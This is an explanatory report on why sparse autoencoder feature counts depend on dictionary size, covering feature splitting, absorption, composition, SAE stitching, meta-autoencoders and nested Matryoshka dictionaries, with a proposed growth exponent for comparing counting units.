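# Counting features in sparse autoencoders: nested dictionaries, meta-autoencoders and feature families

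## How a sparse autoencoder yields a count, and why the count depends on its size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or French text. This has made SAEs a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute.

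The researcher chooses the length of a sparse autoencoder's list of entries before training starts, so that length can't simply be read as the number of features the model represents, where a feature is a property of the input ("this is French"). People want such counts mostly for comparison. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of that year, though they warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features. An auditor might ask whether a newer model has more or fewer of them. Three coarser units might be better to count than single entries: a level of a nested dictionary, a component that a second autoencoder finds inside the first one's entries, or a family of related entries. It is an open question whether any of these gives a count that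 stays steady as the list grows.

### From activations to latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called the activation vector, $\mathbf{x}$. The individual numbers are poor units of analysis. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more features to store than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction in activation space and relies on only a few features being present at once.

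An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give one equation for each of its two halves, the encoder and the decoder. In plainer letters these are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{p}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{q}.$$

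The encoder turns the activation vector into $m$ numbers, and the function $\sigma$ keeps them from going negative and leaves most of them at zero. Each number is the activation of one latent on this input. Each latent also has a decoder direction, a column of the matrix $\mathbf{D}$, which is the vector it adds to the output when it is active. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its latent's activation. A latent is therefore part of the SAE, while a feature is part of what the model represents, so whether a given latent matches a feature must be established case by case.

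Training adjusts the matrices $\mathbf{E}$ and $\mathbf{D}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty), weighted by $\lambda$. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input. In both cases, L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per input.

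### A size set before training

The dictionary size $m$ sets the shape of a matrix, so training cannot change it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

In the series of sparse autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the reconstruction error falls at every doubling in size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. The loss therefore doesn't indicate a right size, as it might if it stopped improving once every feature had its latent. The number of latents in use per token rises only from 35 at the smallest size to 44 at the largest.

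So people choose the dictionary size by rule or by taste. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of robot controllers, used a dictionary with four times as many entries as the activation vector has numbers, then tuned $\lambda$ until roughly 50 latents were active on an average vector. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which analyzes networks that segment medical images, tried multiples of 8, 16 and 32. It settled on 16 because 8 gave broad, blurred latents, while 32 gave fragments and many latents that never fired. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they don't show how many features the robot controller or the image network has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also distinguishes the width of the dictionary, which is a setting, from the number of features, which is unknown.

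The count still rises steeply with dictionary size when only the latents that fire are included. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens, and found about 2%, 35% and 65% dead at their three sizes. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The dead share also depends on the training recipe, which the team expected to improve, and a latent for something rarer than one token in 10 million can be wrongly classed as dead.

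Dictionary size also complicates comparisons between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that a smaller share of latents passed its tests for a specialised function in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, two open models from 2024. But the Llama dictionary had 32,768 latents and the Gemma dictionary had 16,384. As the paper acknowledges, a larger dictionary lowers the percentage even if both models have the same number of specialised latents, and splitting can also push individual latents below the threshold. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between the dictionaries rather than a difference between the models.

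### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the example of a latent for punctuation marks that becomes separate latents for periods, commas and question marks. The larger SAE then has no latent for punctuation in general, although the language model may well use that category.

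The idea comes from Bricken and colleagues, whose main example was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the team decoded the strings it fired on and found that they contained readable ASCII text. From cases like this they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller one returns a coarser summary of them. If so, choosing exactly the right number of latents would be less important. They also noticed that the latents did not form a strict tree, since latents at one size could both split and merge at the next.

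Feature absorption is a related fault that is harder to see, in which a general latent fails to fire on some tokens it should cover and a more specific latent fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for the first letter of a word and looked for latents that tracked the answer. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one detected tokens starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's. Because it fired about five times as strongly, it added a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short"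 latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

They reproduced absorption with four artificial features and an SAE of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then they made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The first latent now fired on feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent, and the second combined the directions of both features. The number of latents still matched the number of features, but two of the latents were wrong. Absorption also appeared in all of the hundreds of real dictionaries they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

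Composition merges independent features into one latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active per input, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active per input, such as "blue square". Adding a third property with three values would give nine separate latents or 27 combined ones, so composition can inflate a count much faster than splitting does.

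All three follow from the training objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a condition that the latents of an optimal dictionary must meet. A pair like "dog" and "labrador" fails it because labradors never occur without dogs. The violation can be removed by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by letting "dog" mean any dog except a labrador, which is absorption. On GPT-2 Small, Dorrell compared about 3,700 well-used latents in pairs and found no violations.

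Simple geometry explains the pressure towards ever finer latents. Suppose two latents with unit directions $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ reconstruct some input with activations $a$ and $b$. Their L1 penalty is $a + b$. A single latent pointing along $a\mathbf{w}_1 + b\mathbf{w}_2$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\|a\mathbf{w}_1 + b\mathbf{w}_2\|$, which is smaller whenever the two directions differ. For perpendicular directions and $a = b = 1$, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. If there are spare latents, merging therefore always lowers the objective, and Dorrell shows that with enough width there is an optimal solution with one latent per data point, or fewer where data points lie along a common ray. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 conjecture, because an unlimited dictionary of this kind would return the training data. The limit is remote, since Bricken and colleagues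 used 8 billion data points and never more than 131,072 latents, and the theorem concerns an idealised dictionary rather than any particular SAE design. Still, the theorem implies that the objective provides no natural stopping point short of the data itself.

### Finer cuts and new finds

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones left out, so merging the split latents and counting the results would not be enough. Leask and colleagues compared their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 of the 1,536 had no near match in the smaller one (a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction there). One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59 over its usual level and the larger one's by 0.29, so the smaller dictionary is missing something. Templeton and colleagues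 also found that the rarer a concept was in the data, the larger the dictionary they needed before a latent for it appeared.

A good unit should cancel the growth that comes from splitting and keep the growth that comes from discovery. Estimates of how much of each there is differ. Bussmann and colleagues, citing the same GPT-2 work, put the share of new latents at about a third per doubling, whereas the pair above gives 43%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) attributes much more of the growth to discovery. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072, which suggests that splitting is less common than the base64 example implies.

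The two categories also overlap. The base64 latent for hidden ASCII text could belong to either, because it is a fragment of an older latent but also marks a distinction that the older latent did not make and that surprised the people who found it.

### A yardstick for growth

We call a unit of counting split-robust if the count stays the same when several finer latents replace one latent and carry the same information. Single latents are not split-robust, because each such replacement raises the count. A split-robust unit would count base64 once, whether the dictionary had one latent for it or three.

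To put a number on the rest, let $C(m)$ be the count of some unit in a dictionary of size $m$. The growth exponent between two sizes is

$$g = \frac{\ln C(m_2) - \ln C(m_1)}{\ln m_2 - \ln m_1}.$$

The exponent $g$ was devised for this reference, and the papers discussed here report their results in other terms. At $g = 1$ the count grows in proportion to the dictionary, and at $g = 0$ it is constant. A count that goes from 100 to 150 when the dictionary doubles has an exponent of 0.58, and ten such doublings multiply the count by 58. The base64 latents went from one to three while the dictionary grew eightfold, which gives an exponent of 0.53. For the live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the exponent is 0.70 both when the dictionary grows from 1 million to 4 million latents and when it grows from 4 million to 34 million.

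A useless unit can still have a low exponent, since a rule that lumped every latent into one family would score 0. A unit that keeps distinct features separate should usually score higher, and the GPT-2 pair gives a rough idea of how much higher. Suppose that each of the 768 older latents remains exactly one unit and that all 657 unmatched latents are new features. The count then rises from 768 to 1,425, an exponent of 0.89. If a third of the larger dictionary is new instead, the exponent is 0.74. Both figures are probably too high, because a narrow fragment whose direction has drifted away from its parent's also lacks a near match and so is counted as new. Still, at these small sizes a unit with an exponent near 0 would be suspect, since it would probably be merging new features into old ones along with the fragments.

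## The case that no dictionary size gives the true units: stitching and meta-autoencoders

The GPT-2 figures above come from a wider argument about whether sparse autoencoders can find the right units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it contains every feature needed to explain the network) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller ones). If a large enough SAE found canonical units, as the 2023 conjecture about "true features" implies, a researcher could count them by enlarging the dictionary until the list of features stopped changing and then taking its length.

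Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size is likely to give the true units, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain many latents that aren't atomic. They test completeness with SAE stitching and atomicity with a second autoencoder, the meta-SAE. They examine uniqueness in less depth. When they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents had a close match in the other dictionary, so this training recipe is fairly repeatable. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that agreement between training runs may depend on the SAE's design.

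### Moving latents between dictionaries

Some latents in a larger dictionary capture information that the smaller one missed, which lowers the reconstruction error. Others are more specific versions of the smaller dictionary's latents, which let the larger SAE describe each input with fewer active latents. Stitching distinguishes the two kinds by moving latents from one SAE into another. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can add or delete terms freely.

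Let $A$ be the set of latents from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set from the larger one, whose quantities carry a prime. The stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{q} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{q}' + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in B} f'_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}'_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{q}'$ are the decoder offsets of the two SAEs. The offsets are mixed in proportion to the number of latents from each SAE, but the mixing hardly matters because the offsets of the GPT-2 dictionaries were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.997).

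The basic test adds one latent from the larger SAE to the full smaller SAE. If the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the sum contains it twice and overshoots, so the error rises. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work by Bussmann and Leask, gives the example of two latents, one in each dictionary, that both fire on the word "with" and have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Adding the larger SAE's latent to the smaller SAE would add the "with" direction twice. By contrast, the smaller dictionary's closest match to the "make sure" latent responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and has a similarity of only 0.35.

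Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sort the larger SAE's latents by direction alone. For each latent $j$ they find its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE:

$$s_j = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{d}'_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}.$$

A latent counts as novel if $s_j$ is below a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise it is called a reconstruction latent, because it mostly gives a finer description of something the smaller SAE already covers. Decoder direction is a reasonable proxy for behaviour here, since among pairs of latents with decoder similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounts for 87% of the variation in how similarly they fire.

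The threshold for GPT-2 is 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. It is near the point where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it, and close to the cosine of 45 degrees. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Leask and colleagues found the switch at about 0.4, or 66 degrees. "Novel" is therefore a stricter label in Gemma than in GPT-2, and the two models' shares of novel latents can't be compared directly.

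Between the dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, the rule works well for novel latents but less well for reconstruction latents. Bussmann and Leask inserted all 1,536 latents one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the error. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised it, as expected, but 281 lowered it, possibly because the L1 penalty makes activations too small and a weakly firing near-copy can make up some of the shortfall. If those 281 do carry something new, novel latents make up 61% of the larger dictionary rather than 43%.

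### Swapping connected groups

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, and the replacement often isn't one for one. Leask and colleagues use a graph to determine which latents to swap together. They link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE if their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents connected by these links, directly or through other latents, form a group. To swap a group, they remove all its latents from the smaller SAE and insert all those from the larger one.

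A group that links one latent in the smaller SAE to several in the larger one is ordinary feature splitting. In other groups, one latent in the larger SAE is linked to several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square". Splitting alone can't produce that pattern, and Leask and colleagues took it as a sign of composition.

They applied the method to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with sizes that double from 768 to 98,304, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. All ten work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model reads and adds to. For GPT-2 they went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings. At each doubling they first added the novel latents one by one, which lowered the error and raised the number of active latents per token. Then they swapped the connected groups,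 which lowered that number again, until the smaller SAE had turned into the larger one. The Gemma pair behaved the same way, and Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two SAEs on Pythia-410M, another small open model.

Adding the 657 novel latents to the 768-latent dictionary, without retraining, lowered its error by almost 10%, while the full move to 1,536 latents lowers it by 18%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore comes from directions the smaller dictionary lacked, which supports the claim that small dictionaries are incomplete. Most individual swaps, by contrast, raise the error slightly, and nearly all reduce the number of active latents, as expected if the larger SAE had mainly found a sparser way to express the same information.

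### What the novel latents do to a count of families

Stitching suggests a way to count families across sizes: treat each latent of the small SAE as one family, assign every reconstruction latent to an existing family, and let every novel latent start a new one. If a third of the latents are novel after a doubling, as Bussmann and colleagues report from this work, a dictionary of $m$ latents and $m$ families gains about $0.67m$ families when it doubles. This gives the exponent of 0.74 mentioned earlier:

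$$g = \frac{\ln 1.67}{\ln 2} \approx 0.74.$$

Neither paper contains this calculation, which is original to this report. For a novel share $\nu$, the exponent is $\log_2(1 + 2\nu)$, so an exponent of 0.1 would need a novel share below 4%.

The calculation assumes that old families do not merge and that novel latents do not duplicate one another. Both assumptions are doubtful. A connected group with several small-SAE latents arguably merges several families into one, and if a fifth of the old families disappeared this way, the exponent would fall to 0.55. A new feature may also be split across several novel latents. With two novel latents for each new feature and no merging, the exponent would be 0.42. With both effects, it would be 0.18, close to the exponent of 0 for a stable count.

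The matching is also somewhat noisy. If 6% of latents lack a match even in a dictionary of equal size, some of the third counted as novel may come from retraining rather than from using a larger dictionary. Subtracting 6% from the novel share gives an exponent of 0.63.

A separate problem is that the exponent of 0.74 holds only for the first doubling, when every latent starts as its own family. After that, the dictionary has more latents than there are families, so adding a third of the next dictionary increases the family count by a larger proportion. Starting from 768, the number of families grows to 1,280, then 2,304, then 4,352, with exponents of 0.74, 0.85 and 0.92, which approach 1. If the share of novel latents stays constant, the number of families therefore eventually grows at the same proportional rate as the number of latents. The family count can level off only if that share shrinks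 towards zero as the dictionary grows.

Bussmann and Leask built "Frankenstein" SAEs, which can serve as a rough check. They started with the dictionary of 768 latents and worked up through the larger ones, adding every latent whose similarity to everything already in the pool was below 0.7. The number of latents in the pool is the number of directions left after removing near-duplicates between dictionary sizes.

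| Largest dictionary in the pool | Families if a third of latents are novel | Latents in the pool of Bussmann and Leask |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 768 |
| 1,536 | 1,280 | 1,425 |
| 12,288 | 8,448 | 10,485 |
| 49,152 | 33,024 | 40,214 |

The pool grows with an exponent of 0.89 over the first doubling, 0.96 from there to 12,288, and 0.97 from 12,288 to 49,152. Taken at face value, these exponents mean that matching latents by direction hardly slows the count's growth.

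The pool probably overcounts features, though. The procedure compares each new latent only with the existing pool, not with others from the same dictionary, so three fragments of one new feature can all get in. It also leaves the reconstruction latents of the middle sizes out of the pool, so a latent in the largest dictionary may closely resemble one of these and still be counted as new because it differs too much from the original latent in the smallest dictionary. The results show signs of such overlap. The pool of 10,485 had about 110 latents active per token, against 44 in the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Adding latents from too many sizes also made the reconstruction worse unless Bussmann and Leask retrained the decoder, since the remaining shared directions added up.

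Composition can also inflate the count of novel latents, because the threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it just counts as a match. An equal blend of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even if all three components are already in the smaller dictionary. Such blends must be fairly rare among the 657 novel latents in the first doubling, because inserting a blend of existing components should raise the error, and only 29 of the latents did so, but larger dictionaries have more room for them.

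### An autoencoder trained on decoder directions

Leask and colleagues built the meta-SAE to find out how much of a large dictionary consists of such blends. It is an ordinary SAE with unusual training data. Its inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE, and no text or model activations pass through it. It approximates each decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as a sum of a few learned directions $\mathbf{u}_k$, the meta-latents, plus an offset $\mathbf{c}$:

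$$\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i = \mathbf{c} + \sum_k a_k(\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{u}_k.$$

Training minimizes the squared distance $\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|_2^2$ across all the latents. The meta-autoencoder enforces sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in a whole batch of inputs. This fixes the average number of active meta-latents per decoder direction but allows the number to vary between directions.

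The training data were the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This is a tiny data set for the field, so the meta-SAE trained on it for 2,000 passes. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per decoder direction, so each meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents on average. The meta-SAE had too few meta-latents to memorise single directions, so it had to learn components that many latents share.

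In the best-known example, a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities and actions. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Some of these meta-latents represent meaning and others spelling, which makes sense for a model that has to predict the next piece of text.

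To check that these decompositions were more than a few good examples, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini written descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. The result shows that the components are usually relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they are the right ones.

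The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so a large part of each direction is typically left over. For Einstein, the remainder could be more components, excluded by the limit of about four, or something specific to Einstein that no combination of general properties captures. In the second case, the model has an Einstein feature in addition to the scientist and German features, and counting only the components would leave it out. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, also concedes that Einstein may deserve his own dictionary entry.

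The decomposition also affects how to read the stitching results. If the Einstein latent were an equal blend of six perpendicular components, its cosine similarity with each would be 0.41. A smaller dictionary could contain all six, and the 0.7 rule would still classify Einstein as novel, even though the meta-autoencoder would treat it as a composite.

Finally, Leask and colleagues found that the 2,304 meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 SAE with 3,072 latents, which was trained on activations, without using the larger dictionary. As a stricter test, they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained only the encoder, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. They conclude that the latents of large SAEs are partly compositions of the latents of small ones, whereas Peng, Kleinberg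 and Garg hold that small-SAE latents are mixtures of large-SAE latents.

### Whether meta-latents can be counted

Meta-latents are attractive as units because in principle they undo both splitting and composition. When a base64 latent splits into latents for letters, digits and encoded text, the three new directions should still share a base64 component, which one meta-latent can represent. Similarly, latents for coloured shapes could be decomposed into meta-latents for each colour and each shape.

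But Leask and colleagues chose the meta-SAE's size, 2,304 entries, before training, just as they chose 49,152 for the dictionary it decomposes. A meta-SAE with 49,152 entries could copy every decoder direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active entry. With fewer entries, it has to share components and accept some error, and the loss does not determine the right size for the meta-SAE either.

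The growth exponent of meta-latents therefore depends on the experimenter's rule for choosing how many to use. If the number is always 2,304, the exponent is 0. Bussmann and colleagues gave each meta-SAE a quarter as many entries as the SAE it was trained on, from 576 for a dictionary of 2,304 up to 9,216 for one of 36,864, which makes the exponent exactly 1. Both values follow from the chosen rule, so neither is informative about the language model.

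A more useful count would fix the reconstruction quality and let the number of meta-latents vary. For example, one could measure how many meta-latents are needed to explain half the variance of the decoder directions, with four active per direction, and repeat this for dictionaries of increasing size. If that number levelled off while the dictionary kept growing, meta-latents would be a serious candidate for a stable unit. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that varies the meta-dictionary size on a fixed SAE. Levinson used 1,800 meta-latents for a dictionary of 20,480 latents, about 9%, without testing other ratios, and lists the effect of that choice as future work.

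The quarter-size meta-SAEs give indirect evidence of how the number of meta-latents needed grows with dictionary size. In ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries, the variance they explained rose with dictionary size, reaching 55% at the largest. Since the ratio of meta-latents to latents was constant, the number needed for any fixed level of accuracy should grow more slowly than the dictionary. That implies an exponent below 1, though the data don't show how far below. For Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together, shared structure stayed roughly constant with size, and the meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance at the largest. The number needed there would grow about as fast as the dictionary, as expected if Matryoshka latents have less splitting and composition for a meta-SAE to undo.

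Even with a well-chosen size, two further problems would remain. First, the meta-SAE's training gives every decoder direction equal weight, however rarely its latent fires. A topic that the dictionary has split into hundreds of latents therefore gets more meta-latents than a topic with a single latent, and the meta-latents retain some of the splitting they are supposed to remove. Second, if 2,304 meta-latents are much like the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, then counting them is close to counting the latents of a small dictionary, and Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments show that small dictionaries are incomplete.

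### Training against decomposition

A meta-SAE can also serve as part of the training process. Levinson trains one alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily. The penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is near 1 when the reconstruction is good and near 0 when it is poor. The parameter $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it drops. The main SAE's loss includes the average penalty with a weight $\lambda_2$. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, which push its directions away from their current reconstructions, and five for the meta-SAE, which tries to catch up. If composition were an unavoidable property of large dictionaries, this should achieve little.

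On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting lowered the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. A language model that judged written descriptions of the latents also did somewhat better at telling real examples from altered ones, scoring 0.248 on average against 0.230, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strongest penalty increased the correlations, and Levinson suggests that such pressure separates directions that are similar for good reason.

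The gains are small. The jointly trained SAE had the better description score in only 51.6% of matched pairs. The 7.5% improvement is relative to one ordinary SAE with an average correlation of 0.00227. Four other ordinary SAEs that Levinson trained as a check averaged about 0.00215. If the measurements are comparable, the improvement over those four is only about 2%.

The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", and the jointly trained one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A latent for "let" became three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" became one for baking and two for web browsers, and the two browser latents have nearly the same meaning. Levinson describes these as gains in atomicity, and the separation of baked cookies from browser cookies clearly is one. But turning one latent into several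 is hard to distinguish from feature splitting, and the second browser latent looks like a plain case of it. Directions that resist decomposition are not necessarily split-robust units. The total also stayed at 20,480 latents, so the method changes what the latents represent but doesn't give a better estimate of how many there should be.

### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose a dictionary size for each task by trying several to see which works best.

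"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" doesn't name a single best dictionary size, and its tests show why. One test used the activation of a single GPT-2 latent to predict a label, such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text. Across eight data sets, accuracy followed no common pattern as the dictionary grew. Another test deleted the latents most relevant to one concept and measured whether a classifier for that concept got worse while classifiers for other concepts did not. Scores generally fell with dictionary size, but not steadily. The paper also acknowledges that its methods don't identify the right size for a given task.

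On this view, a statement like "the model has 40 features for deception" is incomplete without the size of the dictionary and how it was trained. An auditor could still compare two versions of a model using dictionaries of the same size, trained the same way, and report that one has more deception latents than the other at that size. The result might differ at another size, so the auditor would have to repeat the comparison at several.

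It is less clear how far the negative conclusion extends. Leask and colleagues studied two small language models, from 2019 and 2024, using dictionaries of at most 98,304 latents, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. They say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. The incompleteness result is direct evidence about the sizes they tested, and the continued fall in reconstruction error suggests that the largest of these is incomplete too. The evidence on atomicity depends more on the training method, since they attribute composition to the sparsity penalty, and a different objective might not reward it. Two members of the team, Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda, later co-wrote the Matryoshka paper, which describes splitting, absorption and composition as artefacts of a short-sighted training objective that simple changes can overcome.

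## Nested dictionaries that learn broad and narrow features together

Bussmann and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to the usual training objective, which treats the latents as a flat list even though the features of text often form hierarchies. Their alternative, the Matryoshka SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls because it is one dictionary with smaller dictionaries inside it, each of which has to reconstruct the input on its own.

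A nested dictionary might let researchers count features at a single level. If the broad latents stay intact no matter how many narrow ones the dictionary adds, a researcher could count the broad ones and ignore the rest.

### The nested objective

Before training, the researcher chooses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. The first $m_i$ latents form a prefix, and each prefix gives its own reconstruction from the same latent activations:

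$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i = \mathbf{q} + \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

The loss adds up the errors of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The last term is a standard addition that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The first $m_1$ latents contribute to every error in the sum, while the last block contributes to only one. Training therefore pushes the early latents towards features that reduce the error on the most inputs and leaves refinements to the later ones.

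A small example shows why nested prefixes discourage absorption. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and the child never occurs without the parent. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct the input $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ with two active latents, one per direction, or with a single child latent pointing along $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. The second option is absorption, and it uses one fewer active latent. Now put the parent latent in the first of five prefixes and let the child latent appear only in the last. If the parent latent doesn't fire on this input, the first prefix has a squared error of 2, and if it fires, the error is 1. The same difference appears in four of the five terms, which is a large penalty for saving one active latent. When the parent latent fires, a child latent that also contained $\mathbf{p}$ would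 add it twice in the full reconstruction, so training removes $\mathbf{p}$ from the child latent.

This protection doesn't apply when parent and child features fall in the same block, because every prefix then contains both or neither, and the incentive for absorption remains.

One way to narrow the gap is to use random prefixes, drawing new sizes for every batch from a truncated Pareto distribution. Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed sizes on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with three, five and ten prefixes. Random sizes did about as well as fixed ones overall and slightly worse on two of the tests. The researchers used fixed sizes for their main experiment, partly because random ones complicate training across several processors.

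The nested dictionaries enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, the same batch-wide ranking of activations that the meta-SAE uses. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this ranking, so the result for one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch. All the prefixes share one ranking, and none of the activations it keeps are reserved for the early latents.

### From a toy tree to Gemma 2

The first test used artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, in which a child could occur only when its parent did. Inputs contained 1.23 features on average. Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing whenever one of their children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true directions with only slight overlap between features. The conditions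 were favourable, because the researchers supplied the correct number of latents and steered the Matryoshka SAE towards the correct average sparsity. The experiment supports the explanation of absorption, but it doesn't test whether nested training could discover the number of features.

The second test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, active on "she", "her", "girl" and names like "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a broad latent for female words that still included these names, as well as separate latents for female names in general, "Lily" and "Sue".

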